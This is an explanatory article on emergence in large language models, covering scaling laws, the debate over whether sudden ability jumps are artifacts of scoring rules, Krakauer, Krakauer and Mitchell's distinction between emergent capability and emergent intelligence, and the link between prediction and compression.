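# Emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence in large language models

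## Two meanings of emergence

A system of many interacting parts shows emergence when it has properties that the parts do not have by themselves. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, gives two examples: a single gold atom is not shiny, and a single water molecule is not wet. Since 2022, researchers on artificial intelligence have also used the word for an ability that small language models lack and large ones have. The two meanings are easy to confuse, partly because writers on both sides cite the same 1972 essay by a physicist. Much of the argument about whether language models are intelligent depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

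### Language models, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the parameters by running the network over a huge body of text, the training data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next tokens more probable.

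A model's loss is the average penalty for its predictions, so lower is better. The penalty for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Loss falls very regularly as models grow. A scaling law is a formula for that fall, usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in parameters, data or computing power lowers the loss by about the same proportion, provided the other two also increase enough. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the measured points lie very close to the fitted line over several orders of magnitude. The line has to flatten somewhere, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Within the range that the line covers, though,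 a developer can estimate a model's loss before training it.

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages. The loss is an average over a large body of text, and any one task accounts for a tiny part of it, so performance on that task can change fast while the loss barely moves.

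### Abilities that appear with scale

Most later work uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). By this definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller ones. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some threshold size, then climbs well above chance.

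Three-digit addition is the standard example. Versions of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters or fewer got at most around 1 percent of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8 percent and the 175-billion version 80 percent. Wei and colleagues catalogued many more cases, 137 by the count in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. One of these cases shows that performance can stay flat as models grow and still improve at a larger size. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the design of the network. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

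The threshold for an ability can change, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. Their definition concerns only test scores, so any ability whose curve is flat and then rises qualifies, whatever happens inside the network. "Ability that appears with scale" is a plainer name for what they defined.

### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual gains. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this point into a full alternative explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

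If a model gets each digit of a sum's three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all three right is p × p × p, or p³. The usual scoring rule, exact match, awards a point only when all three are right. In this example, p rises in equal steps as the models grow.

| Chance that each digit is right | Expected wrong digits out of three | Whole three-digit answer right | Whole ten-digit answer right |
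|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8% | almost never |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily, by 0.6 at every step, but the exact-match score gains less than 6 points in the first step and almost 49 in the last. Longer answers make the exact-match curve flatter at the start and steeper at the end.

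Working backwards from GPT-3's scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent gives digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 percent. The apparent leap from 8 to 80 percent is then roughly a doubling of digit accuracy in a model more than thirteen times as large, with no model of intermediate size. These figures are only illustrative, because carrying means the digits in a sum are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an approximation.

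"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" bases its general argument on a scaling law in which the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. Since loss is −log p, the chance of getting one token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting k tokens right in a row is roughly p^k. When k is large, accuracy therefore rises sharply with model size even though the loss falls smoothly.

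"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that sudden jumps in ability can result from how models are scored. It tests this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When scored by wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When scored by exact match on many more questions, even the smallest models performed above chance; the earlier zeros came from tests too short to detect rare successes. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two scoring rules, exact match and a right-or-wrong grade for multiple choice, accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence. The paper also shows that a strict enough scoring rule can produce jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

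Some of this is less conclusive than it looks. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong but misses the correct sum, 9724, by 7,000. Partial credit for such an answer is of little use to anyone who needs the sum. They add that part of the smoothness comes from plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 looks modest. Wei and colleagues had already noted that the scoring rule cannot explain why performance on the individual steps rises above chance.

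The same multiplication applies to skills as well as digits. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a "multiplicative emergence effect", in which a task requires several skills at once, and the ability to do it seems to appear suddenly even though each skill improves smoothly. Someone who knew the right skills beforehand could forecast when the ability would appear, but the skills are much easier to identify afterwards.

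### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Research results do not fully support either the original claim or its rebuttal, though introductory accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still present the debate in those terms. The scoring rule accounts for a large share of the reported jumps, especially in arithmetic, but several still appear under a different rule. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) therefore seems right to reject both "all emergence is a mirage" and "no emergence is a mirage".

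Berti and colleagues review claims of emergence that have survived criticism. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose abruptly, even under scoring that gave credit for partial confidence. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, their models memorised almost none of the facts, and the transition was visible in the loss itself. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling models from many developers, with different data and training methods, would blur a jump even if every model family had one.

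A different kind of explanation for sudden leaps in capability is chance. A model's parameters begin at random values and its training text comes in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two separate groups, one that succeeded on the longer numbers and one that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Researchers normally train only one model per size because of the cost, so they will see a leap when the run at one size falls in the failing group and the run at the next size falls in the successful one.

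The groups stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring rule cannot fully explain the separation. One change in their experiment was abrupt. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, well before the depth at which most runs succeeded. Their evidence for actual language models is weaker. They took a trained model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers in 80 different ways, and retrained each version on news mixed with exam questions. Two groups formed again, but they differed mainly in whether the model answered in multiple-choice format at all.

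Another deflationary argument is that larger models get better at one general skill, picking up a task from examples, rather than crossing a separate threshold for each task. Many of the tests in Wei and colleagues' catalogue put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. Using such examples without any change to the model's parameters is called in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2024) tested four model families on 22 tasks and found almost no emergent abilities without the examples. The exceptions were a test of memorised knowledge about Hinduism and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Berti and colleagues doubt that the result applies to later models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Even for the older models, the argument does not explain how the network picks up a task from examples.

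### Emergence in complex systems

Wei and colleagues trace their definition of emergence to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay that is not about sudden improvement at tasks. Anderson argued against the view that only research on the fundamental laws of physics is fundamental research. He accepted that everything obeys those laws, but denied that anyone could start from them and reconstruct the behaviour of large collections of particles. He argued that scientists need new concepts and laws at each level of complexity, and that finding them takes as much invention as the level below did. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, for 30 years before they explained it.

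Three molecules illustrate his point. Ammonia is a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, and quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base and turn the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with some 40 atoms, never flips, so its left-handed and right-handed forms are in practice different substances, although the laws of physics involved do not distinguish left from right. The same laws govern all three molecules, but handedness is a useful concept only for the largest.

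*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) applies this tradition to language models and illustrates it with fluids. A litre of air holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for momentum. Fluid dynamics uses only a few bulk quantities at each point, such as density, pressure and flow velocity. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining. An effective theory is a set of rules that uses only the summary variables and still predicts what the system does. For example, engineers design pipes and wings with the equations of fluid dynamics, which don't include individual molecules.

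What makes such a theory possible is screening off. Call the values of the summary variables at one moment the macrostate. The macrostate screens off the details if

P(next macrostate | macrostate, details) = P(next macrostate | macrostate).

The left side is the probability of the next macrostate given the present macrostate and the motion of every molecule, and the right side is the probability given the present macrostate alone. If the two are equal, the molecular information does not improve the prediction. They differ when the macrostate leaves out too much. For example, if it includes only the density of the air in each part of a room, and not the direction of flow, information about the molecules would improve the prediction. Adding flow velocity and temperature to the macrostate removes almost all of that advantage.

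Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, turn this repair into a general procedure. One starts with the observable quantities and refines the description until it predicts its own future as well as any finer description would. They also note that a description can meet this standard trivially. If one lumps every possible condition of the system into a single state, the prediction that the system will be in that state tomorrow is always correct but uninformative, so a coarse-graining must also keep something worth predicting.

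A good summary is also useful for control, not only prediction. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer that executes the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, not on the electrons in the transistors. Setting a and b is enough to fix c, so the level of the program is self-contained for both purposes. Researchers can check for this in a neural network by changing an internal variable and observing what happens to the output.

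### A jump without a new description, and the reverse

A network could add three-digit numbers by looking up sums in a table with an entry for each of the 810,000 ordered pairs. Suppose it stores the digits of each sum separately, with occasional errors, and that larger networks make fewer errors. As the networks grow, digit accuracy rises gradually and exact-match accuracy rises sharply, as in the p³ calculation. The exact-match curve fits the definition of emergence given by Wei and colleagues, even though the largest network still uses a table with 810,000 entries. It has not replaced the table with a short rule that carries digits, and no summary variable screens anything off.

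Emergence can also occur without an abrupt change. In a small region of gas holding 100 molecules on average, molecules moving in and out at random shift the density by about 10 percent. With a million molecules the figure is 0.1 percent, and it keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number. Describing the gas as a fluid becomes steadily more accurate, and there is no threshold at which one more molecule turns it into a fluid. Krakauer and colleagues accordingly do not require an abrupt change for emergence, and McKenzie finds that nobody has established discontinuity or unpredictability as either necessary or sufficient for it. A network could also reorganise internally with no change in its score. If it had memorised the whole addition table and then, with more training, came to use a carrying rule, it would score 100 percent before and after.

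An abrupt change in behavior and a new underlying structure sometimes appear together, as when water freezes, and some researchers require both in their definition of emergence. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) calls a capability emergent only if several tasks improve nonlinearly at once and the improvement corresponds to the model learning some structure in the process that generated its data. This definition is reasonable, but a graph of test scores can show only whether the tasks improve nonlinearly, not whether the model has learned the structure, which requires a separate check.

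Krakauer and colleagues focus on what happens inside the network. They call a capability emergent only if success at a task comes with a new coarse-grained representation in the network that produces the success. They reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for the internal use of such representations to solve a broad range of problems, where the network reuses them efficiently, with small modifications, instead of developing a new mechanism for each problem.

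## The case that language models have capabilities but not intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues apply their two definitions to language models and find the evidence for emergent capability suggestive but incomplete. They say that nobody has yet demonstrated emergent intelligence. David Krakauer is president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, and Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist there. John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. They first posted the paper in June 2025 and revised it that September.

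### Five conditions for emergence

They say any claim of emergence requires a predictive coarse-graining. They also list five other conditions: scaling, criticality, compression, novel bases and generalization. They say "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these five hold.

Scaling means that adding more components of the same kind reorganises a system, so that a new and shorter description fits it. A loss that falls steadily along a single power law does not meet this condition, because it is not evidence of any change inside the network. Better evidence would be a different exponent above some network size, together with an internal change that explains it. Krakauer and colleagues reject one popular candidate, double descent, in which a growing network's error on new data falls, rises as the network fits accidents of its training data, then falls again. Ordinary regression,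 the fitting of a line or curve to points, can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a new organisation. They accept a related result, unpublished at the time, in which Guth and Ménard found that the peak of double descent coincided with a change in the statistical structure of a network's weights. They call that an emergent capability outright, but the network was convolutional, a type used mostly for images, and not a language model.

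Criticality is a rapid change of organisation as a control variable passes a threshold. Iron, for example, becomes magnetic when it cools below a certain temperature. Temperature is the control variable, and magnetisation measures the new organisation. To show criticality in a language model, a researcher would have to vary one thing and find an internal quantity that changes sharply along with the test score. The usual graph of score against scale does not show this, because scale combines billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of interdependent text, or both, and the score measures only the model's output.

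Compression requires the network to compute its answers from an internal summary of the data, so that altering the summary alters the answers. The paper's main candidate is OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. The authors question how compact this representation is and how much the predictions depend on it.

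A basis is a small set of elements that combine to produce a much larger set. A screen, for example, mixes three primary colours into millions. A language model would meet the condition of novel bases if it had discovered its own small set of internal elements and recombined them to encode many different sentences or problems. Krakauer and colleagues say that researchers know rather little about whether language models do this.

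Generalization, the last condition, means that what a system learned on one task helps it with a different one. The paper's example is the brain's spatial maps, groups of neurons that evolved to represent places and also process information unrelated to space. The paper's evidence on language models is mixed. Some models trained on text could extrapolate the behaviour of physical and mathematical systems from a series of numbers, with no further training, but several other abilities that researchers had called emergent turned out to be fragile. The condition has also become harder to test. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast interview, Mitchell says that she does not know how to talk about transfer when a model has been "trained on everything", especially in a field like mathematics.

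This list is ambiguous about whether the network itself must use the short description. Engineers use fluid dynamics to describe a gas, but the gas does not use it. Scaling and criticality could hold for a network in the same way, if scientists found a short description that predicted its behaviour. Compression requires more, because the network itself has to work with the summary variables. Emergent intelligence means the *internal* use of coarse-grainings, so a short description that only scientists use would not count towards it.

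### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

When water freezes, every molecule follows the same laws and undergoes the same drop in temperature. The crystal forms through simple interactions among identical molecules, without anything assigning each one its place. Krakauer and colleagues call this knowledge-out emergence. They use the term knowledge-in emergence for systems such as brains, economies and language models, which take in structure from a complex environment and whose parts are adjusted individually by learning or evolution. For example, training gave each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters its own value in response to text by people who already knew grammar, arithmetic and history.

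The order in an ice crystal can come only from the interactions of its molecules, but orderly behaviour in a trained network can also come from the training data. This limits what a test score can prove. A model could score highly on addition by applying a carrying rule or by recalling memorised sums.

In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell gives the example of an AI system that did very well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still do the task when researchers gave it the questions without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions happened to correlate with the right answers. She also describes what psychologists call performance without competence, as when a student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution without understanding the principle fails on a slightly different version.

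Krakauer and colleagues accept that systems shaped by learning or evolution can show emergence, and they list five examples. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from close neighbours, matches their direction and stays with the group, and the flock steers around obstacles. In a content-addressable memory, simple units switch on or off according to the signals they receive from one another, and the network can restore a damaged pattern. The other three are insects that coordinate by leaving chemical traces, stripes and spirals that form when activating and inhibiting chemicals spread at different rates, and the filters that cells in the visual system develop for picking out contrast.

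In all five cases, scientists can identify both a local mechanism and the global property it produces. The paper argues that the global property alone would not have been enough. For most abilities of language models, researchers have identified only the global property.

### A model with no summary at all

As a knowledge-in system absorbs more of its environment, it may eventually contain a separate counterpart for every independent way the environment can vary. In this limiting case, the model would resemble a map drawn at one-to-one scale. It would predict very well, and Krakauer and colleagues point out that it would neither contain nor need a coarse-grained internal model.

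How much this matters for language models depends on how much information about the world the training text already contains. The paper considers three possibilities. Language might be a roughly complete, compressed description of the world. It might mirror an inner language in which people think. Or it might act as a programming language, so that training on enough of it installs programs in the network without anyone intending to. The paper offers no definitive evidence for any of the three, but concludes in each case that the more information the text contains, the weaker the claim that a model's abilities are emergent. For instance, a physics textbook already states the effective theory, so a model that learns to apply it may only have copied a coarse-graining that people discovered.

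The same reasoning explains many of the sudden jumps in test scores. A program that lacks its final loop fails every time. Adding the loop makes it work every time, so its score jumps without any new level of description.

The limiting case shows that good performance does not logically require a compact internal model, but not that real models come anywhere near the limit. For some tasks they can't. A table of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers would fit easily in a large network. But there are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, more than 400 million for every parameter in GPT-3, so a network that added ten-digit numbers reliably would need something much shorter than a table. It could still rely on a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that each cover some of the cases, instead of a general method.

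### From capability to intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues would not call a language model intelligent even if researchers found coarse-grained representations behind many of its abilities. They explain why with the example of a pocket calculator, which contains very efficient methods. One of them, CORDIC, finds sines and cosines through a series of small rotations that need little more than addition. But engineers put these methods there, and the calculator cannot draw an analogy between two of them or modify one to do a new job.

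A gifted mathematician, by contrast, is often poor at arithmetic but is good at seeing that two different problems have the same form. The paper quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematics is "the art of giving the same name to different things". It calls this doing "more with less", which means explaining a growing number of phenomena with a modest set of ideas, whereas doing "more with more" means adding new ideas for each new phenomenon.

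Their main example is the inverse square law. Anything that spreads out evenly from a point covers the surface of a growing sphere, and a sphere of radius r has area 4πr². Sound of total power P from a small source in open air therefore has intensity

I = P / 4πr²

at distance r, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the intensity. The gravitational force between two masses has the same form, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. Replace the masses with electric charges, use a different constant, allow for the fact that charges can repel as well as attract, and the formula gives the electrostatic force. Someone who understands the first case needs only small changes to get the others. This is what the definition of emergent intelligence means by reusing a coarse-graining with small modifications.

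People also pass such ideas on easily. They can teach mathematics with a few sentences and figures, without copying the connections in one brain to another. In an experiment cited as evidence, verbal instruction gave people in minutes a neural organisation that otherwise took laborious trial and error. On this view, human intelligence is emergent in the full technical sense because it consists in finding effective theories. Everyday psychology is one such theory, since a person can often predict what a friend will do from the friend's beliefs and desires, and knowing about individual neurons would add little.

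Krakauer and colleagues see little reason to expect this from language models. They argue that evolution pushed brains to be efficient, whereas developers have trained models to score well on one benchmark after another. They also quote researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on the "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. On this view, a language model is more like a vast collection of calculators than a mathematician.

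David Krakauer held much of this view long before language models were prominent. In a 2015 interview for Nautilus' *Ingenious*, he defined intelligence as finding simple solutions to complex problems, and used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Someone who turns the faces at random might solve the cube after many lifetimes, while someone who keeps turning the same face never will. An intelligent solver has rules that guarantee a solution within a fixed number of moves.

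Astronomers had kept adding epicycles, circles that ride on other circles, to their model of the planets. Kepler replaced these with ellipses, which Newton then explained with a single law of force, the inverse square law. In 2015, Krakauer offered this history as an example of genius, which he distinguished from intelligence, but the 2025 paper uses the same law to illustrate intelligence itself. That is a very high standard, and Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that almost all intelligent human action would fail to meet it.

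### What the paper concludes

David Krakauer is blunter in interviews than in the paper, which draws more limited conclusions. In July 2025 he told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that people are confusing knowledge with intelligence, and that current AI does less with more.

Krakauer and colleagues sort the claims of emergence in language models into three groups: sharp improvements with scale, abilities that nobody specifically trained for, and internal models of the world. They call the evidence provocative in each group, especially the third, but incomplete in all of them. Claims in the first two groups depend on assumptions that nobody has conclusively verified: that the ability is new and general and does not rely on memorised examples or other shortcuts, that simpler models lack it, and that nobody could have expected it from the size of the model and its training data. Krakauer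 and colleagues also warn that accurate next-token prediction is a fragile guide to whether a network has an internal world model.

They write that intelligence is "as of yet, an unproven feature" of language models. Their remarks about benchmarks make clear that they expect that the models lack it, but they present no experiment that rules it out. They also offer no theory of which tasks a network can learn simply by growing and which require it to reorganise.

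Someone who accepts the paper's argument about intelligence can still expect AI to become far more capable. The paper predicts that many abilities of language models will exceed human ones, as calculators have done in arithmetic for a century. *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), a Nautilus essay by Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, assumes for the sake of argument that machines will solve science's practical problems faster and faster. It argues that scientists would still have work to do, because technology is largely about optimising on a task, while science is often a pursuit of understanding.

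### Less of what?

By July 2026, when Quanta Magazine recorded its interview with Mitchell, an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's long-standing question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution combined two areas of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. From the outside, this looks a lot like the analogy-making that the 2025 paper reserves for mathematicians. Mitchell agreed that the solution was creative, but she wanted to know how much reasoning the model had generated and how many wrong paths it had followed. She recalled a much older program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred, nearly all of them junk, and left a person to pick out the interesting ones.

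Her question about the resources a solver uses exposes a weakness in the slogan "more with less". A solver can use less of at least five different things, and using less of one can mean using more of another.

| Less of what | An example | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | One law of gravity explains both the orbits of planets and the fall of an apple | Calculating an orbit from the law takes more work than reading it off Kepler's ellipse |
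| Parameters, or memory | A carrying rule replaces a table of 810,000 sums | Each answer takes several steps instead of one lookup |
| Training data | A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model | The child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped |
| Examples of a new task | A language model picks up a task from a few solved cases in its prompt | The model first needed an enormous amount of training data |
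| Energy per answer | A pocket calculator multiplies on a tiny amount of power | The calculator can do only what its designers built in |

David Krakauer drew on several of these on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show when GPT-4 was new. He observed that the HP-35, a 1970s Hewlett-Packard calculator with about one kilobyte of memory, did arithmetic better than GPT-4. Weak arithmetic looks like a dated complaint now that AI has had success with an Erdős problem, though the difference in size remains. He also estimated that a person learns from 1.5 megabytes of language data, and a large model from hundreds of gigabytes. The figure for a person is hard to believe as a measure of what a child hears, since 1.5 megabytes of plain text is only about 270,000 words, which most children hear within a few months. It is more plausible as an estimate of what a speaker stores. With a corrected figure, the child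 would still learn from less data than the model, but by a smaller factor.

The show's host, Jim Rutt, compared his own learning of war games with a program's. He estimated that he had played about 3,000 sessions of some 200 different games, or around 15 sessions per game, and said he could pick up an unfamiliar one quickly by recognising familiar patterns. A program he once built to play such games needed millions of sessions of a single game. We can't infer much about current models from Rutt's program or GPT-4, but the example shows the difference between how much a learner has seen in total and how much more it needs when the task changes, which are easy to confuse.

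The 2025 paper uses these measures without ranking them. It objects that language models have too many parameters and use too much energy. It praises mathematicians for needing few ideas, and people in general for needing few words of instruction. Its direct definition of intelligence requires fast, economical problem-solving that uses little energy, and methods that the solver can easily modify and repurpose.

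On the podcast, Krakauer used the HP-35 calculator's tiny memory as a point against GPT-4, while in the paper a calculator is the standard example of a device that is capable but not intelligent. Both points can hold only if small memory and low power are not enough for intelligence. According to the paper, a calculator has no way to turn an old method to a new use. The most important of the five quantities should then be the ones that measure reuse, namely how few new concepts and how few examples a system needs when it meets a different kind of problem. A language model's size and the amount of text it needs would count against it less directly. They might be signs that it stores cases separately, but they could also be what it needs to acquire ideas that it later reuses efficiently.

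The definition also includes energy use, which is harder to interpret. A system that reused ideas brilliantly but consumed a power station's output would meet only part of the definition. Judging by energy alone gives odd results even for people. In Nautilus, Krakauer remarked that if we judge intelligence by how efficient solutions are and how much energy neurons need to produce them, the system that controls movement is arguably more intelligent than the frontal cortex, which people associate with deliberate thought. He seemed happy to accept that, but few people who ask whether a language model is intelligent mean this kind of efficiency.

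### Does training towards a target rule out emergence?

Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and no designer or selection process aimed at that property. Krakauer and colleagues contrast this with software. They note that all engineered systems have to screen off microscopic details, yet people rarely call these systems emergent, because someone designed or trained them to behave as they do. They add that if extensive training is "programming" a global property into a network, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". Applied strictly, this standard would disqualify as emergent almost everything that developers deliberately train language models to do.

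The strict rule would also disqualify some of the paper's own examples. Insects that leave chemical trails find and use food efficiently, and natural selection presumably favoured the trails for that reason. For flocking, the paper cites a 1987 computer-graphics model by Craig Reynolds, who wrote rules for individual birds to produce a convincing flock on screen. If flocking counts as emergent even when a programmer was aiming for it, having a target does not by itself rule out emergence.

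Mitchell's earlier research is an even clearer case. She and the physicist James Crutchfield worked with cellular automata, grids of simple cells that each update according to the state of their neighbours. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly kept and varied the automata that did best on a hard computational problem, so success at the problem was the target from the beginning. When they examined a successful automaton, they could explain its computation in terms of particles that collided according to definite rules, although the algorithm had specified nothing about particles. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she and her colleagues thought of this as "a kind of emergent computation".

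Training a language model is similar in that it rewards the network for giving the true next token a high probability but does not specify how. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, describe the behaviours of such models as "more often discovered than engineered". That is less true of abilities that developers train for directly, such as solving exam problems. Direct training makes an ability less surprising, but it leaves open what produces the ability inside the network. For example, a reward for correct sums does not determine whether the network ends up with a table or a carrying rule.

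The paper's remark about programming is therefore better read as a warning about evidence than as part of the definition. Mitchell has since gone further than the paper, saying in the same interview that she thinks current AI systems also have emergent computations, which are "not easy to find, but they're there". If she meant "emergent" in the paper's strict sense, she was saying that language models have emergent capabilities, but not that they have emergent intelligence.

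## The case that better prediction already requires compact models

Krakauer and colleagues hold that language models could keep gaining capabilities without becoming intelligent. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as an example of the opposite view. In the 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, Hinton said that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

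One argument for expecting scaling to produce intelligence starts from data compression, which means storing the same information in a smaller file. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. It cites Marcus Hutter, who launched a prize in 2006 for compressing human knowledge, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. If they are right, capability and intelligence develop together, because beyond some point a network can predict better only by forming compact internal models of whatever produced the text.

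### Predicting text and compressing it

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content. The ideal code for a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, in proportion to the probabilities a language model gives them. If the true first token has probability 1/4, its share is a quarter of the interval. The method then divides that quarter among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text.

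The width of the final interval is the product of all the tokens' probabilities, and the compressed file is a binary number that identifies this interval. Each extra binary digit halves the width of the interval that a number can identify, so a token with probability 1/2 adds one bit and a token with probability 1/4 adds two. To recover the text, another computer runs the same model to reconstruct the intervals and, at each step, picks the token whose interval contains the number.

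When used to compress text, a model that gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 1/4 produces a file of 2,000 bits. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 reduces the file to 1,000 bits. The loss is the same quantity in natural-logarithm units, where one bit is about 0.69, so when training lowers the loss on a text by a tenth, the compressed text also shrinks by a tenth.

The reverse conversion, from compressor to predictor, works only for some compressors. It involves checking how much each possible next token would lengthen the compressed file and treating the tokens that add least as the most likely. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that next-token predictors are equivalent, to within 2 bits for a whole text, to compressors whose codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts, as arithmetic coding does. For compressors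 in general, the equivalence fails if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of these one-way functions is an assumption behind much of cryptography.

Suppose a file contains a million random-looking bits from a generator, followed by the short seed from which the generator computed them. A compressor can read the seed at the end and store only that. A predictor that reads from left to right has no practical way to work out the seed before reaching it, so nearly every random-looking bit takes a full bit to encode. A text can therefore have a very short explanation that no practical next-token predictor can use. The case for intelligence through compression requires only that a predictor can be converted into a compressor, which is always possible.

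### Compression and test scores

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied arithmetic coding to the predictions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, image fragments and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Wikipedia shrank to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip, a common compression program. The images shrank to 48.0 percent, compared with 58.5 for the PNG image format, and the speech to 21.0 percent, compared with 30.3 for the FLAC audio format. (These are the figures in the paper's results; its abstract gives 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 for speech.)

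Chinchilla's developers had trained it mainly on text, so it must have picked up the patterns of pixels and sound largely from the pieces it was compressing. A 3.2-million-parameter network that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0 percent of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. This difference is some evidence that training on varied text gives a large model methods that also work on other kinds of data.

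Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed for recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean that scores fell in an exact straight line as bits per character rose. The models came from many developers and differed in size, design and training data, so the pattern does not come from one developer's methods.

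A later study, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on more programming languages and more kinds of task. It found that the logarithm of the score, not the score itself, had a straight-line relationship with bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956. Saving a tenth of a bit per character therefore multiplies the score by roughly the same factor everywhere, which adds more points for a good compressor than for a poor one. One would expect this if the last savings required the hardest abilities, although the curve of scores has to flatten before it reaches 100 percent.

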